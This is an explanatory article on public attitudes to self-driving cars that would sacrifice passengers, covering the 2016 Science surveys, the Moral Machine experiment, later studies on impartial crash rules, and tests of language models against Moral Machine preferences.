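# Public opinion on self-driving cars that would sacrifice their passengers: the 2016 surveys and the Moral Machine experiment

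## The crash dilemma and the surveys behind the 2016 paper

Self-driving cars could prevent a large share of road deaths by replacing drunk and distracted drivers. They will still crash sometimes, and in rare cases the software may determine whether the pedestrians in the road or the passenger in the car will die. Jean-François Bonnefon of the Toulouse School of Economics, Azim Shariff of the University of Oregon and Iyad Rahwan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) asked Americans about such cases in 2015. Their paper, *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, came out in *Science* in June 2016, and Science in the Classroom's *Driving on autopilot* reprints it with notes for students. Most respondents approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more lives, but they were much less keen to buy one.

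### Background

A human driver in an emergency reacts in a split second, and nobody expects the reaction to follow a principle. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan argue in *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles* that manufacturers, who write their software long before any crash, have time to deliberate and therefore a duty to do so. Manufacturers cannot avoid the choice by leaving the case out of the code, since the car will then do whatever its general rules for braking and steering produce.

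The choice resembles the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which someone must choose between letting several people die and causing the death of fewer. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from a track with five workmen onto a track with one. The driver will injure someone either way, so Foot thought it clear that he should do the least injury he can. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, gave the choice to a bystander at a switch, who would kill nobody by doing nothing, and held that the bystander may also turn the trolley. A car heading for pedestrians is closer to Foot's case, because staying on course means running them down. It differs from Foot's tram in that swerving endangers the people inside, and in that people must be persuaded to buy it.

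Classic utilitarians hold that an act is right only if it produces the greatest possible balance of good over bad for everyone, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* explains. The surveys use "utilitarian" more narrowly, to describe a self-driving car whose software minimises deaths in an unavoidable crash, even if its own passengers die. A self-protective car protects its passengers whatever the harm to others. People can favour utilitarian cars without being utilitarians. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, point out that people commonly think it is better to save more lives, whereas utilitarians also demand that people give no priority to themselves or their families.

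No such car was on sale in 2015, so the surveys could record only stated preferences, which are what people say they would choose in a hypothetical case rather than what they do.

### How the surveys worked

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan ran six online surveys with 1,928 participants between June and November 2015. They recruited US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and paid each 25 cents. Every survey ended with an easy question about the scene, such as how many pedestrians were on the road, and the researchers excluded participants who got it wrong, typically about 10%. Younger people and men were consistently more enthusiastic about self-driving cars, so the researchers adjusted their analyses for age and sex.

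*Autonomous Vehicles Need Experimental Ethics* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), an earlier draft of the 2016 paper, gives the wording of the dilemma and describes three surveys whose designs match studies one, four and five of the published paper. In a typical version, a self-driving car is travelling at the speed limit down a main road with one passenger when ten people suddenly appear in its path. The car can swerve into a barrier, which kills the passenger and leaves the ten unharmed, or stay on its path, which kills the ten and leaves the passenger unharmed. The car could not brake instead, and both outcomes were certain. A picture showed the two options.

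### Approval of sacrifice

In study one (182 participants), 76% thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians (95% confidence interval 69 to 82). Participants also rated the most moral way to program such cars, on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise the number of casualties), and the median answer was 85. Fewer, 67%, thought that manufacturers would actually program cars to sacrifice the passenger, with a median rating of 70. If anything, respondents expected cars to do less to minimise casualties than they thought was moral, in contrast to a common fear in science fiction that machines will sacrifice people for the greater good.

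Study two (451 participants) varied the number of pedestrians from one to 100. When the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian, 23% of participants approved. Approval rose with the number of lives saved, up to about the level in study one, and participants strongly preferred the sacrifice when it would save at least five people.

A rule that only counts deaths favors neither choice when one life is weighed against one other, so people who rejected the sacrifice in that case, where approval was 23%, were not rejecting the rule. They may have given the passenger's life some extra weight. They may also have disliked the swerve itself, since saving the pedestrian in these scenes always means turning the car off its course. Respondents in study four gave few points to a car that swerved into one pedestrian to save another, which hints at a dislike of swerving because the passenger was in no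 danger.

In study three, 259 participants imagined themselves in the car alone, with a co-worker, or with a family member, according to the annotated figures in Science in the Classroom. They rated the sacrifice as less moral with a relative on board than when riding alone. Even with a relative in the car, participants on average still leaned towards calling the sacrifice moral, with a rating above the midpoint of the scale (confidence interval 54 to 66).

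### Willingness to buy

Participants in the same study then rated how likely they would be to buy each kind of car, on a scale of 1 to 100. With a family member aboard, the median was 19 for the utilitarian car and 50 for the self-protective car, which would kill 10 or 20 pedestrians to keep the two of them safe. This gap made the paper famous, because the same participants had just called the utilitarian car more moral.

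In study four, 267 participants divided 100 points among several algorithms three times, once for how moral each one was, once for how comfortable they would be with other people's cars using it, and once for how likely they would be to buy a car that used it. The algorithm of interest always swerved when people were in the road. It did well on all three questions among participants who read that the swerve would kill one pedestrian to save ten. When the swerve would kill the car's own passenger to save ten, the algorithm received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for likelihood of purchase.

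In the 2015 draft, participants split their points among three algorithms: always stay on course, always swerve, and choose at random. If the published study kept that set, as it seems to have done, 33 points is an equal share, and the typical respondent considered the self-sacrificing car no better or worse a purchase than the average alternative. Bonnefon and colleagues described the draft's result similarly, with respondents split between cars that would sacrifice them, cars that would not, and cars that would pick at random. Study four therefore shows that a clear moral favourite loses its lead when people think about their own car. It does not show that people refuse to buy it, and study three is stronger evidence on that point.

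### Attitudes to regulation

If people want utilitarian cars on the road but hesitate to buy them, a government could require such cars. The last two surveys measured how people would react to that requirement.

In study five, 376 participants considered scenarios in which a human driver or an algorithm could sacrifice the person in the car to save one or ten pedestrians. They rated the sacrifice as equally moral whether the driver or the algorithm made it, with a median of 70. They supported legally enforcing the sacrifice more for algorithms than for human drivers, but average support was below the midpoint of the 0 to 100 scale in every scenario. Support was highest for an algorithm that saved ten lives, with a confidence interval of 33 to 46.

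The draft suggests several reasons why people might accept such a law more readily for machines. A computer can calculate instantly and without emotion, and it can reliably obey the law, so nobody has to decide how to punish a driver who flinched. A law ordering people to kill themselves would also raise obvious ethical problems. However, the extra tolerance for regulating machines appeared mostly among participants who imagined a stranger in the car. Those who imagined themselves in it showed no significant difference in their tolerance for regulating humans and machines.

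In study six, 393 participants imagined riding alone, with an unspecified family member, or with their own child. They said whether the government had a duty to enforce rules that minimise casualties, and whether they would consider buying a car with and without such rules. Support for regulation was again lukewarm. In the most favourable scenario, with the participant alone in the car and ten pedestrians to save, the confidence interval for support was 36 to 48. The median likelihood of buying was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for a regulated one.

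The fall from 59 to 21 is the largest gap in the paper, but some of it may come from people who dislike the government deciding the matter, whatever it decides. The question also did not specify how the unregulated car would behave, so the 59 is not a rating of the self-protective car.

### Why the authors call it a social dilemma

A social dilemma is a situation in which each person gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if everyone does. In a town where everybody sometimes rides and sometimes walks, fewer people die in unavoidable crashes if every car is utilitarian, so each resident's overall risk falls. But any one resident would be safer still in a self-protective car while everyone else's car remained utilitarian. If all residents act on that incentive, the town ends up with only self-protective cars and more deaths. "The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles" compares this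 with parents who object to compulsory vaccination because they want to minimise the perceived risk to their own child, even though this increases the risk to other children.

The survey answers fit the pattern of a social dilemma well. People rated utilitarian cars as the most moral and approved of other people owning them, but were reluctant to buy one themselves. Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist who wrote a commentary on the paper for *Science*, agreed with the label in MIT News' *Driverless cars*, since a social dilemma is defined by the tension between self-interest and the collective interest. The fit is less exact for someone who rides everywhere and rarely walks, because that person gets little protection from other people's utilitarian cars and clearly benefits from self-protective ones. How many people face the dilemma therefore depends on how they travel, which the surveys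 do not show.

### Why regulation could cost lives

Governments often solve social dilemmas by requiring everyone to cooperate. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan saw two obstacles to requiring the utilitarian setting in self-driving cars. Most people seemed to disapprove of such a rule and, more seriously, it might put buyers off self-driving cars altogether. If these cars are much safer than human drivers, more people could die because buyers stayed with ordinary cars than the utilitarian setting would save.

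Some illustrative arithmetic shows how easily this could happen. Suppose that self-driving cars prevent a share *r* of the deaths that human drivers would have caused over the same distance, and that the utilitarian setting prevents a further share *s*. Let *A* be the share of all driving that switches to self-driving cars without regulation, and *B* the share that switches with it. Lives saved are then proportional to *A* × *r* without regulation and to *B* × (*r* + *s*) with it. Regulation comes out ahead only if

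*B* / *A* > *r* / (*r* + *s*).

If *r* is 0.80 and *s* is 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.80/0.81, or about 98.8%, so a rule that deters more than about 1.2% of adopters causes more deaths than it prevents. In a country with 40,000 road deaths a year, where half of all driving would switch to self-driving cars without regulation, the unregulated cars would save 16,000 lives a year. With the utilitarian setting and the same number of adopters, they would save 16,200. If the rule reduced the share of driving that switches from 50% to 49%, they would save 15,876.

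These values of *r* and *s* are guesses. The 2016 paper cites an estimate that self-driving cars could eliminate up to 90% of accidents, but that is an upper limit rather than a measurement, and nobody knows *s*. If these dilemmas are exceedingly rare, as the paper states, *s* must be small, and a smaller *s* makes the margin even thinner. Because the two shares cannot add up to more than one, with *r* at 0.80 no utilitarian setting could make up for losing more than a fifth of adopters. With *s* at 0.01, it would take eighty years of the utilitarian setting to make up for one year in which nobody adopts.

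The sum doesn't show whether a rule would drive buyers away, or how many. It also counts against making cars self-protective. Shariff and colleagues warn that such cars risk public outrage, and outrage could slow adoption just as fear does. The psychologist Kurt Gray was less worried. He said in Science News that accidents would decline even if every car protected its passengers, because such cars "won't speed, won't drive drunk and won't text while driving". Gray would give up *s* to get *r*. That is reasonable if *s* is tiny, though pedestrians would have to accept a somewhat larger share of the remaining risk.

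### What a rating of 21 means

Press coverage reported these ratings as decisions. Scientific American reported that many participants "balked at the idea of buying" a car that might sacrifice them. MIT News wrote that respondents were only one-third as likely to purchase a regulated car (21 divided by 59). It also quoted Rahwan as saying that "everybody wants their own car to protect them at all costs".

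Saying that people "would not buy" a utilitarian car overstates the results. Participants rated how likely they were to buy, and nothing in the surveys links a point on that scale to actual sales. A fall from 59 to 21 is a large drop in enthusiasm, but it is no reason to think that sales would fall by two-thirds. In study three, even the self-protective car had a median rating of only 50, so at least half the participants rated their likelihood of buying one at or below the middle of the scale. A good part of the apparent resistance to utilitarian cars may be doubt about self-driving cars of any kind.

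The purchase questions also came right after a scene in which the participant died, in some versions with a relative. A real buyer would have more to consider. By the arithmetic above, even a utilitarian car could be much safer for its passengers than an ordinary car. Shariff and colleagues argue that manufacturers should stress this absolute reduction in risk, so that a small disadvantage relative to pedestrians does not overshadow it. Later purchase studies asked the question in other ways.

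The authors acknowledged that Mechanical Turk workers do not necessarily represent the US population, although studies of moral judgement rely on them heavily and tend to get robust results. They also acknowledged that their scenarios contained no uncertainty, whereas real software would deal in probabilities. The paper's example is a car that could avoid a motorcyclist by steering into a wall, where its passenger would be more likely to survive the crash than the rider would be to survive being hit. It is hard to guess how respondents would have answered that, because a passenger who accepts a small risk to spare someone else a large one is not making the sacrifice the surveys described.

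They also wrote that the gap in study six reflected opinion when the issue was very new to the public, and might not last. In the 2015 draft they had hoped that social norms in favour of utilitarian cars would soon form. Every respondent lived in the United States, and they acknowledged in the paper that cultures differ in their attitudes to sacrificing some lives to save others. The three authors and their colleagues launched a website called the Moral Machine to gather choices on a far larger scale.

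## The Moral Machine: 40 million choices from around the world

The Moral Machine, an online game in which visitors decided who should die in a series of crashes, launched in June 2016, the same month as the paper on the social dilemma. By December 2017 it had collected 39.61 million decisions from about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), which Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan co-wrote, reported the results in *Nature*. Players chose which people the car should save, as well as whether it should sacrifice its passenger to save more people, which had been the main question in the 2016 surveys.

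### How the game worked

In every scenario, the brakes of a self-driving car suddenly fail. A picture shows two outcomes, one if the car stays on course and one if it swerves, and the player clicks on the one they think is better. Each outcome kills one group of one to five characters and spares another. The 20 characters include a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a doctor, an executive, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, and swerving kills the car's passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The result of each choice is certain, and players have no way to say that the two groups should count equally.

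Each session had 13 scenarios. Two scenarios tested each of six factors: humans or pets, more or fewer characters, young or old, women or men, fit or large, and higher or lower social status. The remaining scenario was entirely random. The software randomised three more factors throughout: which group would survive if the car stayed on course, whether the choice involved passengers or only pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This gave about 26 million possible scenarios. After each session, players saw how their choices compared with the average and could fill in a survey about themselves.

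When a scenario tested age, both sides had the same number of people, matched by gender. When it tested group size, the same characters appeared on both sides and one side had extras. Only the random scenario could make a player weigh one child against two adults. The main results therefore show that people favour the young and larger groups, but not how many adults they would sacrifice for a child.

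### How the choices became scores

A player who saved the passengers in the example above may have wanted to save the young, save the people in the car, or put jaywalkers last. A single choice isn't enough to tell which. Conjoint analysis estimates how much each feature matters from many choices between options that differ in several randomised features. Over millions of scenarios, young characters are as likely as old ones to be passengers or to be in the car's path. If players still spare the young more often, age must be the reason.

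The score for each factor is its average marginal component effect (AMCE), which is the average change in the probability that players spare a group when one feature of the group changes. For age it is

AMCE = P(spared, if younger) − P(spared, if older),

averaged over all the other features. The result was 0.49. This does not mean that 49% of players chose the young. According to the supplement by Awad and colleagues, every age scenario set a younger group against an older one (children against adults, adults against the elderly, or children against the elderly), so the two probabilities add up to 1. Two numbers that add up to 1 and differ by 0.49 are 0.745 and 0.255. Players therefore spared the younger group in about 75% of these choices.

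The scores, and therefore the ranking of the factors, also depend on which groups the game paired. If it had also paired young groups with other young groups, age could not have affected those choices. Awad and colleagues expected that giving such scenarios equal weight would halve the scores for age, gender, fitness, status and species, but leave the score for numbers unchanged.

The AMCE is an average, so it can also be positive when most people do not share the preference. Suppose that 40 of 100 players always spare the young, and the other 60 do so in 4 cases out of 10. The young then survive in 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.40 = 64% of choices and the old in 36%, so the AMCE is +0.28, even though 60 of the 100 players lean towards sparing the old.

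### What players preferred

The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2025) put players' preference for humans over pets at about 0.6, which means players chose humans about 80% of the time. They put the preference for people crossing legally at 0.3 to 0.4, for higher status at 0.3 and for fit characters at 0.2. The preferences for women over men and for pedestrians over passengers were about 0.1. The preference for staying on course was the weakest, at 0.06, or 53% of choices.

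Few people in the 2016 surveys approved of killing the passenger to save a single pedestrian. One possible reason was a dislike of swerving. If that dislike is as slight as it appeared in the game, it cannot explain much of the survey result, although the two studies differed in their participants and questions.

Awad and colleagues also compared characters one at a time, using the random scenarios. The probability that players would spare a girl was 0.15 higher than for an adult, and the probability for a cat was 0.16 lower. Players spared the baby most often, followed by the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman, and they spared the criminal less often than the dog.

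Players' characteristics made little difference. Awad and colleagues analysed responses from 492,921 people who completed the optional survey on age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics changed any preference by as much as 0.1, and none reversed one. Men and women both favoured female characters, for example, but women did so more strongly. The article prints two of the most notable effects as 0.06% and 0.09%, but these are probably fractions, meaning 6 and 9 percentage points, because the regressions predict a yes-or-no choice. Effects of that size are modest but not negligible, since the overall preference for women was only about 0.1.

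### Three groups of countries

To compare countries, Awad and colleagues took the 130 with at least 100 respondents and calculated nine AMCEs for each. They put the nine factors on a common scale and ran a clustering procedure, which starts with every country on its own and repeatedly merges the groups that are most alike. Three large clusters emerged:

- The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. Scandinavian and Commonwealth countries form subgroups within it.
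- The Eastern cluster contains Japan, Taiwan and other East Asian countries, together with Islamic countries such as Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- The Southern cluster contains most of Latin America, as well as France and some territories with French influence.

Players in the Eastern cluster had a much weaker preference for sparing the young and people of higher status, while those in the Southern cluster had a stronger one. Southern players also favoured women and fit characters more strongly than other players did, but had a weaker preference for humans over pets. Western players were the most inclined to let the car stay on course. Players in all three clusters favoured pedestrians over passengers, and people crossing legally over jaywalkers, to about the same extent.

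Countries differ mostly in how strong these preferences are. The score for sparing more lives ranges from about 0.4 to 0.6 across countries, so even where the preference is weakest, players saved the larger group in roughly 70% of choices. Ng and Kasneci (2026), in *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, make the same point about the preferences for larger groups, younger people and higher status. The project's website rescales each country's score so that the weakest preference becomes 0 and the strongest 1. On that scale Japan scores 0.00 for sparing more lives and the United States 0.68, but Japanese players still favoured the larger group. Gender comes closest to an exception, since players favoured women in nearly all countries, but not all.

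The common scale also makes small differences look large. Country scores for staying on course range only from about 0 to 0.09, while scores for sparing humans over pets range from about 0.3 to 0.7. The clustering weights both factors equally, so a gap of a few hundredths on staying on course can separate two countries as much as a far larger gap on sparing humans.

The clusters only partly match known cultural regions. Awad and colleagues divided the countries into nine groups and compared them with the nine regions of the Inglehart–Welzel map, which is based on surveys about values. About 59% of the countries belonged to the most common cultural region in their group, far more than random grouping would produce. Some groupings were still odd, with Brazil placed alongside Russia and Poland, and Vietnam and Tunisia alongside Britain and the United States. Language does not seem to explain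 the clusters, because much the same ones appeared when the researchers used only choices players made from the pictures, without opening the written descriptions.

### What the differences go together with

Awad and colleagues then checked whether the preferences of a country's players were related to its culture and institutions. They used rank correlations, which range from −1 to 1 and measure how closely two rankings of the countries agree.

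| Characteristic of the country | Measure from the Moral Machine | Correlation | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | Preference for sparing more lives | 0.50 | 87 |
| Individualism | Preference for sparing the young | 0.43 | 87 |
| Rule of law | Preference for sparing people who cross legally | 0.30 | 122 |
| Economic inequality | Preference for sparing higher status | 0.41 | 98 |
| Women's health and survival relative to men's | Preference for sparing women | 0.29 | 104 |
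| Cultural distance from the United States | Distance from US preferences | 0.49 | 72 |

The correlations are moderate, and even one of 0.5 leaves three quarters of the variation in the rankings unexplained. The effects can also be small. For example, a rise of one standard deviation in the rule of law was associated with a rise of 3.4 percentage points in the preference for sparing people who cross legally.

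These correlations do not show what causes the differences, and the researchers did not claim that they do. They suggested that people in collectivist cultures favour the young less because those cultures stress respect for elders, and that people in countries with weak institutions are more tolerant of jaywalking because they see more rule-breaking. Both explanations are plausible, but individualism, wealth and the rule of law tend to occur together, so their effects are hard to separate. The main relationships held when the researchers controlled for several other factors, but such controls cannot rule out unmeasured causes.

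Awad and colleagues raise a more mundane possible explanation for the result on inequality. People of higher status may be overrepresented among the players, especially in very unequal countries. If they favour characters like themselves, the correlation would reflect who played the game rather than what people in the country as a whole believe.

### Who played

People heard about the game, chose to visit the site and often shared their results, so the players were not a random sample. About 70% of those who completed the survey were men, most of them college-educated and in their twenties or thirties. Countries such as the United States, Russia, Canada, Germany and France supplied far more players than others, so the "global" averages lean towards their preferences.

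Among other replies, the researchers argued that the players resemble the internet users who are most interested in self-driving cars and most likely to buy them early. That is a reasonable defence for a study of early customers, but pedestrians will share the road with these cars whether they are interested or not.

They also used a method called post-stratification to test whether a more representative group would change the results. They sorted the American respondents into 300 categories by age, gender, income and education, and gave more weight to categories that were scarcer in the game than in census data. They had to leave out the categories with no players, which made up less than 4% of the census sample. The five strongest preferences barely changed. The only clear change was in the preference for pedestrians over passengers, the one closest to the question of the 2016 surveys.

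Post-stratification assumes that a 60-year-old woman who played the game has the same preferences as other women of her age, income and education who did not. The researchers call this a strong assumption. They carried out the test only for the United States. The assumption matters more in countries where few people use the internet or where the sample barely passed the minimum of 100.

They also argue that the data agree with independently compiled cultural maps and economic statistics. Random clicking would not produce such agreement, so the game evidently recorded real differences between countries. But if young, educated men were overrepresented everywhere, they could shift every country's scores in the same direction without changing the pattern between countries. The agreement therefore supports the comparisons between countries better than it supports the exact level of any preference.

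The direction and order of the preferences stayed the same when the researchers counted only each player's first completed session, before the player could see a summary and adjust. Players who read the written descriptions had stronger preferences than those who relied on the pictures, so unclear drawings probably made the published scores too low.

### From preferences to decision rules

Awad and colleagues wrote that policymakers should know about public preferences but need not follow them. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2018), by Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues including Awad, Dsouza and Rahwan, used the data more directly, proposing a decision rule based on voting. The researchers estimated from each player's choices how much weight that player gave to each feature, then averaged the weights across players. In a new dilemma, the car would choose the outcome that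 scores highest on the average weights.

Such a rule can decide cases that no player saw, but it has the same problem as averages. In the invented example above, the 40 players who always spare the young would receive large weights for youth, and the 60 who mildly favour the old would receive small weights in the other direction. The rule would therefore spare the young, although a majority vote would spare the old.

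### Scoring language models against the players

More recently, researchers have put Moral Machine scenarios to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, tested four of them and found that they broadly shared the human preferences for saving people over pets and more lives over fewer, but often held them more rigidly. bin Ahmad and Takemoto extended the test to 52 models. They calculated nine AMCEs for each model and measured its distance from the human scores:

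distance = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²],

where each *m* is a score for the model and each *h* is the matching human score. A distance of zero would mean that the model had the same nine averages as the players. The closest model, a version of GPT-4 from January 2024, had a distance of 0.6. The median was 0.9 for proprietary models and 1.2 for open-source ones, and newer versions were not consistently closer.

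Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, compared 75 model configurations and found that the distance from human preferences fell by about 21% for every tenfold increase in model size. He calls this better "alignment", but cautions that nobody has yet shown that a smaller distance means better moral judgement in practice, and that the human scores come mostly from Western countries.

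A model that answered by tossing a coin would score zero on all nine factors and so be at a distance of roughly 1.1 from the players. The median open-source model in the 2025 study was no closer than that. A model that ignored age, gender, fitness and status but matched the players exactly on the other five factors would be at a distance of about 0.6, the same as the closest real model. Impartiality requires ignoring those four features, yet doing so increases a model's distance from the players. A small distance shows that a model resembles the average player, including in the preference for executives over homeless people.

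The models' answers may also be less stable than the scores suggest. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels of the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" almost entirely reversed the preferences of one small model, Llama 2 7B. They also found that Takemoto's 2024 scenarios distributed features unevenly between the two labels, so a model that always picked "Case 1" would appear to have moral preferences. With balanced scenarios, the much larger Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer to all 16 versions of the prompt in only about 13% of cases, though it was fairly consistent about saving more lives and saving people over pets. Larger models were less biased toward particular labels, which could account for part of the improvement with size.

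A single human average is also a poor standard for models that people use in many countries. Ng and Kasneci replaced the crashes with decisions about whom a robot should help first. They tested four models in English, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, and compared their choices with the preferences of players in the United States, China, Japan and Mexico. The models often chose the larger group almost every time, whatever the country, so their choices did not reflect the differences between countries that the Moral Machine had found. They matched those differences nearly twice as well in English and Spanish as in Chinese and Japanese.

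## Studies that changed the question: equal treatment, point of view and purchase

Players of the Moral Machine had to save one group or the other, and the 2016 surveys never asked anyone to imagine being the pedestrian. Later researchers offered a third answer, asked respondents to take the pedestrian's point of view, or told them more about the car they might buy. These changes altered several of the best-known results, some drastically.

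### When people can choose equal treatment

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argued that a forced choice cannot reveal a wish for equality because every answer favours somebody. They asked 2,352 people, in samples that roughly matched the US and British populations, eight questions about how to program self-driving cars, one for each Moral Machine factor except humans versus pets. One group of 1,129 had to say, for example, whether cars should kill elderly people to save children or kill children to save elderly people. The other 1,223 could also answer that cars should treat the lives of children and elderly people equally.

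Participants who were forced to choose leaned the same way as players of the game, with 87.7% saving women over men. Among those who could also choose equal treatment, 97.9% did. Since participants were randomly assigned to a version, at least 85.6% of them (87.7 + 97.9 − 100) would apparently save women if forced to choose but treat the sexes equally if given that option.

Bigman and Gray asked about gender alone, so even a faint preference could settle the answer and produce a figure as high as 87.7%. In the Moral Machine, where players spared women in only about 55% of choices, other features could outweigh that preference. A lopsided answer about a single feature shows how many people lean one way, but very little about how strongly.

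"Treat equally" also sounds kinder than killing anyone, so Bigman and Gray reworded the option for a second study of 843 Americans. In the new wording, the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still chose it, with 92.6% wanting the car to ignore gender, 88.8% fitness and 84.7% status. Lawfulness was the exception, as 53.1% wanted the car to spare people who obeyed the law over those who broke it.

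In a third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One used only structural features, such as how many people would die and whether the car would have to swerve. The other also used personal features such as age, gender and status. The structural car received 89.9% of the votes. However, the second car combined all the personal features, so participants could not choose a car that favoured children but not the rich.

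### The reply from the Moral Machine researchers

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in their reply to Bigman and Gray, pointed out that the word "kill" appeared in the first two answers but not the third. It would be just as accurate to describe equal treatment as a car that kills children and elderly people indiscriminately. They saw the second study's rewording as only partway to that description, but even so, it reduced support for equal treatment by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Support for ignoring age fell from 77.3% to 61.1%. Support for ignoring gender fell by only about five points, so the objection does little to weaken that result.

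They also argued that players who thought age irrelevant could have decided every case on other grounds, such as whether the car would swerve. If millions had done so, the score for age would have been close to zero rather than 0.49. This shows that players used age when they had to choose, but not that they would have used it if they could have opted for equal treatment. Bigman and Gray's figures for gender show how much answers can differ between those two situations.

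The reply's better evidence came from a page that the 2018 article had not reported. After their 13 decisions, players could set a slider for each of the nine factors, with the midpoint meaning that both groups should count equally. Among the 585,531 players who moved at least one slider, the most common setting was equality for gender, fitness, pedestrians versus passengers, and staying on course, but not for saving humans, more lives, the young or people crossing legally. The sliders clearly differed from the game only on status. Players had favoured high-status characters in the game, but on the sliders they mostly wanted to treat them the same as everyone else.

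Each slider, though, started at a rough estimate of the player's own preference, calculated from the choices they had just made, rather than at the midpoint. A player who left the age slider alone was counted as favouring the young if their earlier choices had leaned that way. More than 99% of players who saw the page moved at least one slider, but that figure doesn't show how many of the nine each player moved.

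Awad and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for each factor using only the players who had moved that slider, and got much the same pattern. This is a fairer test, but people who adjust a starting value often stop too close to it. The test also leaves out players who were happy with a slider that already stood near the middle. But the result for status shows that the starting position did not determine the answer, since many players evidently moved that slider to the midpoint. Starting every slider in the middle, or at a random position, would have settled the matter.

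The two teams disagree mainly about age, and less overall than the exchange suggests. Both found that people do not want cars to consider gender, fitness or status when given the option to say so, and both found considerable support for sparing people who obey the law.

### Impartiality and the rule that completes it

Telling a car to treat people equally does not settle what it should do in a crash. Suppose it is heading for a woman and can avoid her only by hitting a man. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, describe what most people want in such a case as impartiality, which means deciding without regard to the victims' personal features. Impartiality rules out choosing to hit the man because of his sex, but it allows the car to toss a coin, to stay on course and kill the woman, or to alternate from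 one crash to the next.

Some cases need more than one rule. A car about to hit a mother and child might be able to swerve to save either one, but not both. Staying on course would kill them both, so a rule of saving the most lives requires the car to swerve, but doesn't determine which way. Paulo and colleagues suggest combining that rule with random choice, so that the car picks at random which of the two to save.

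The researchers tested three impartial rules (inaction, random choice and alternation) on 102 participants in November 2023. Each participant answered nine questions, which paired each rule with three dilemmas (a child or an elderly person, a doctor or a homeless person, a man or a woman). In one question, for example, the car could run over the doctor, run over the homeless person, or alternate between the two. Participants chose the impartial option 76% of the time when it meant inaction, 67% when it meant random choice and 61% when it meant alternation.

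Participants never chose directly between inaction and a coin toss, so the ranking shows which rule drew more people away from picking a victim. Paulo and colleagues suggest that some may have chosen inaction because it avoids a deliberate killing rather than because it is impartial. In the Moral Machine, the preference for staying on course had been the weakest of the nine. The two results are compatible, because people may give inaction little weight against a child's life and still choose it when they do not want to pick a victim.

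The type of victim mattered more than the rule. Participants chose the impartial option in about 90% of cases for gender and 74% for status, but in only 41% for age, saving the child in the rest. The sample is small, and the figures are not strictly comparable with Bigman and Gray's because the options differed. Still, support for ignoring age was 77% when the option was "treat equally", 61% when it mentioned killing, and 41% when it named a specific rule, while support for ignoring gender was about 90% or more in all three cases. The preference for the young is therefore at least partly real, while the preference for women seems to come mostly from forcing people to choose.

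Paulo and colleagues discuss an earlier study by De Freitas and Cikara (2021), which found that people were less outraged by a car that chose its victims at random than by one that deliberately killed members of a particular group, even when that group was not the one they favoured. Paulo and colleagues think people like the impartiality of random choice rather than the randomness.

Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021), in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, tested random choice with real losses. Students in a laboratory earned an average of €8.70 at a tedious task. Some then had to choose between cancelling one person's earnings, cancelling two people's, and letting a computer pick between those outcomes with equal probability. Among 52 students who knew that nobody would actually lose money, 56% cancelled one person's earnings and 35% let the computer pick. Among 50 whose choices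 were real, the figures were 48% and 46%. With groups this small, the rise from 35% to 46% could easily be chance, but in both groups at least a third let the computer pick rather than choose the option that was sure to harm fewer people. On average, the computer's pick would cancel the earnings of 1.5 people instead of one.

*Navigating the social dilemma of autonomous systems* (2025) proposes that choosing at random whom to save could make self-sacrificing machines easier to sell, because users would keep some chance of surviving. In a crash involving one passenger and ten pedestrians, flipping a fair coin instead of always sacrificing the passenger would raise the passenger's chance of survival from zero to a half, but it would also raise the expected number of deaths from 1 to 5.5.

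### Passengers and pedestrians

Frank, Chrysochou and colleagues (2019), in *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, adapted the Moral Machine's pictures for seven studies and asked people to imagine being the passenger, the pedestrian or an observer. In the first study, people chose whether the car should kill one passenger or one pedestrian. Among the 609 Americans in the analysis, 32% of those in the passenger's place chose to kill the pedestrian, compared with 23% of those in the pedestrian's place and 31% of observers. People favoured themselves, but most of those in the passenger's place still chose to sacrifice the passenger.

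That is surprising, because only 23% of participants in the 2016 paper approved of sacrificing a passenger for a single pedestrian. Frank and colleagues found no sign that people disliked swerving, which might have explained the earlier figure. When they reversed the scene, so that the car would hit a barrier unless it swerved into the pedestrian, the answers barely changed. The pedestrian's right to be in the road may matter more. Frank and colleagues drew their pedestrians on a crosswalk, whereas those in the 2016 scenes suddenly appeared in front of the car. In their seventh study, 128 people in a Danish laboratory made 84 choices each. The odds that participants would sacrifice the pedestrians were 3.6 times as high when the pedestrians were crossing on red.

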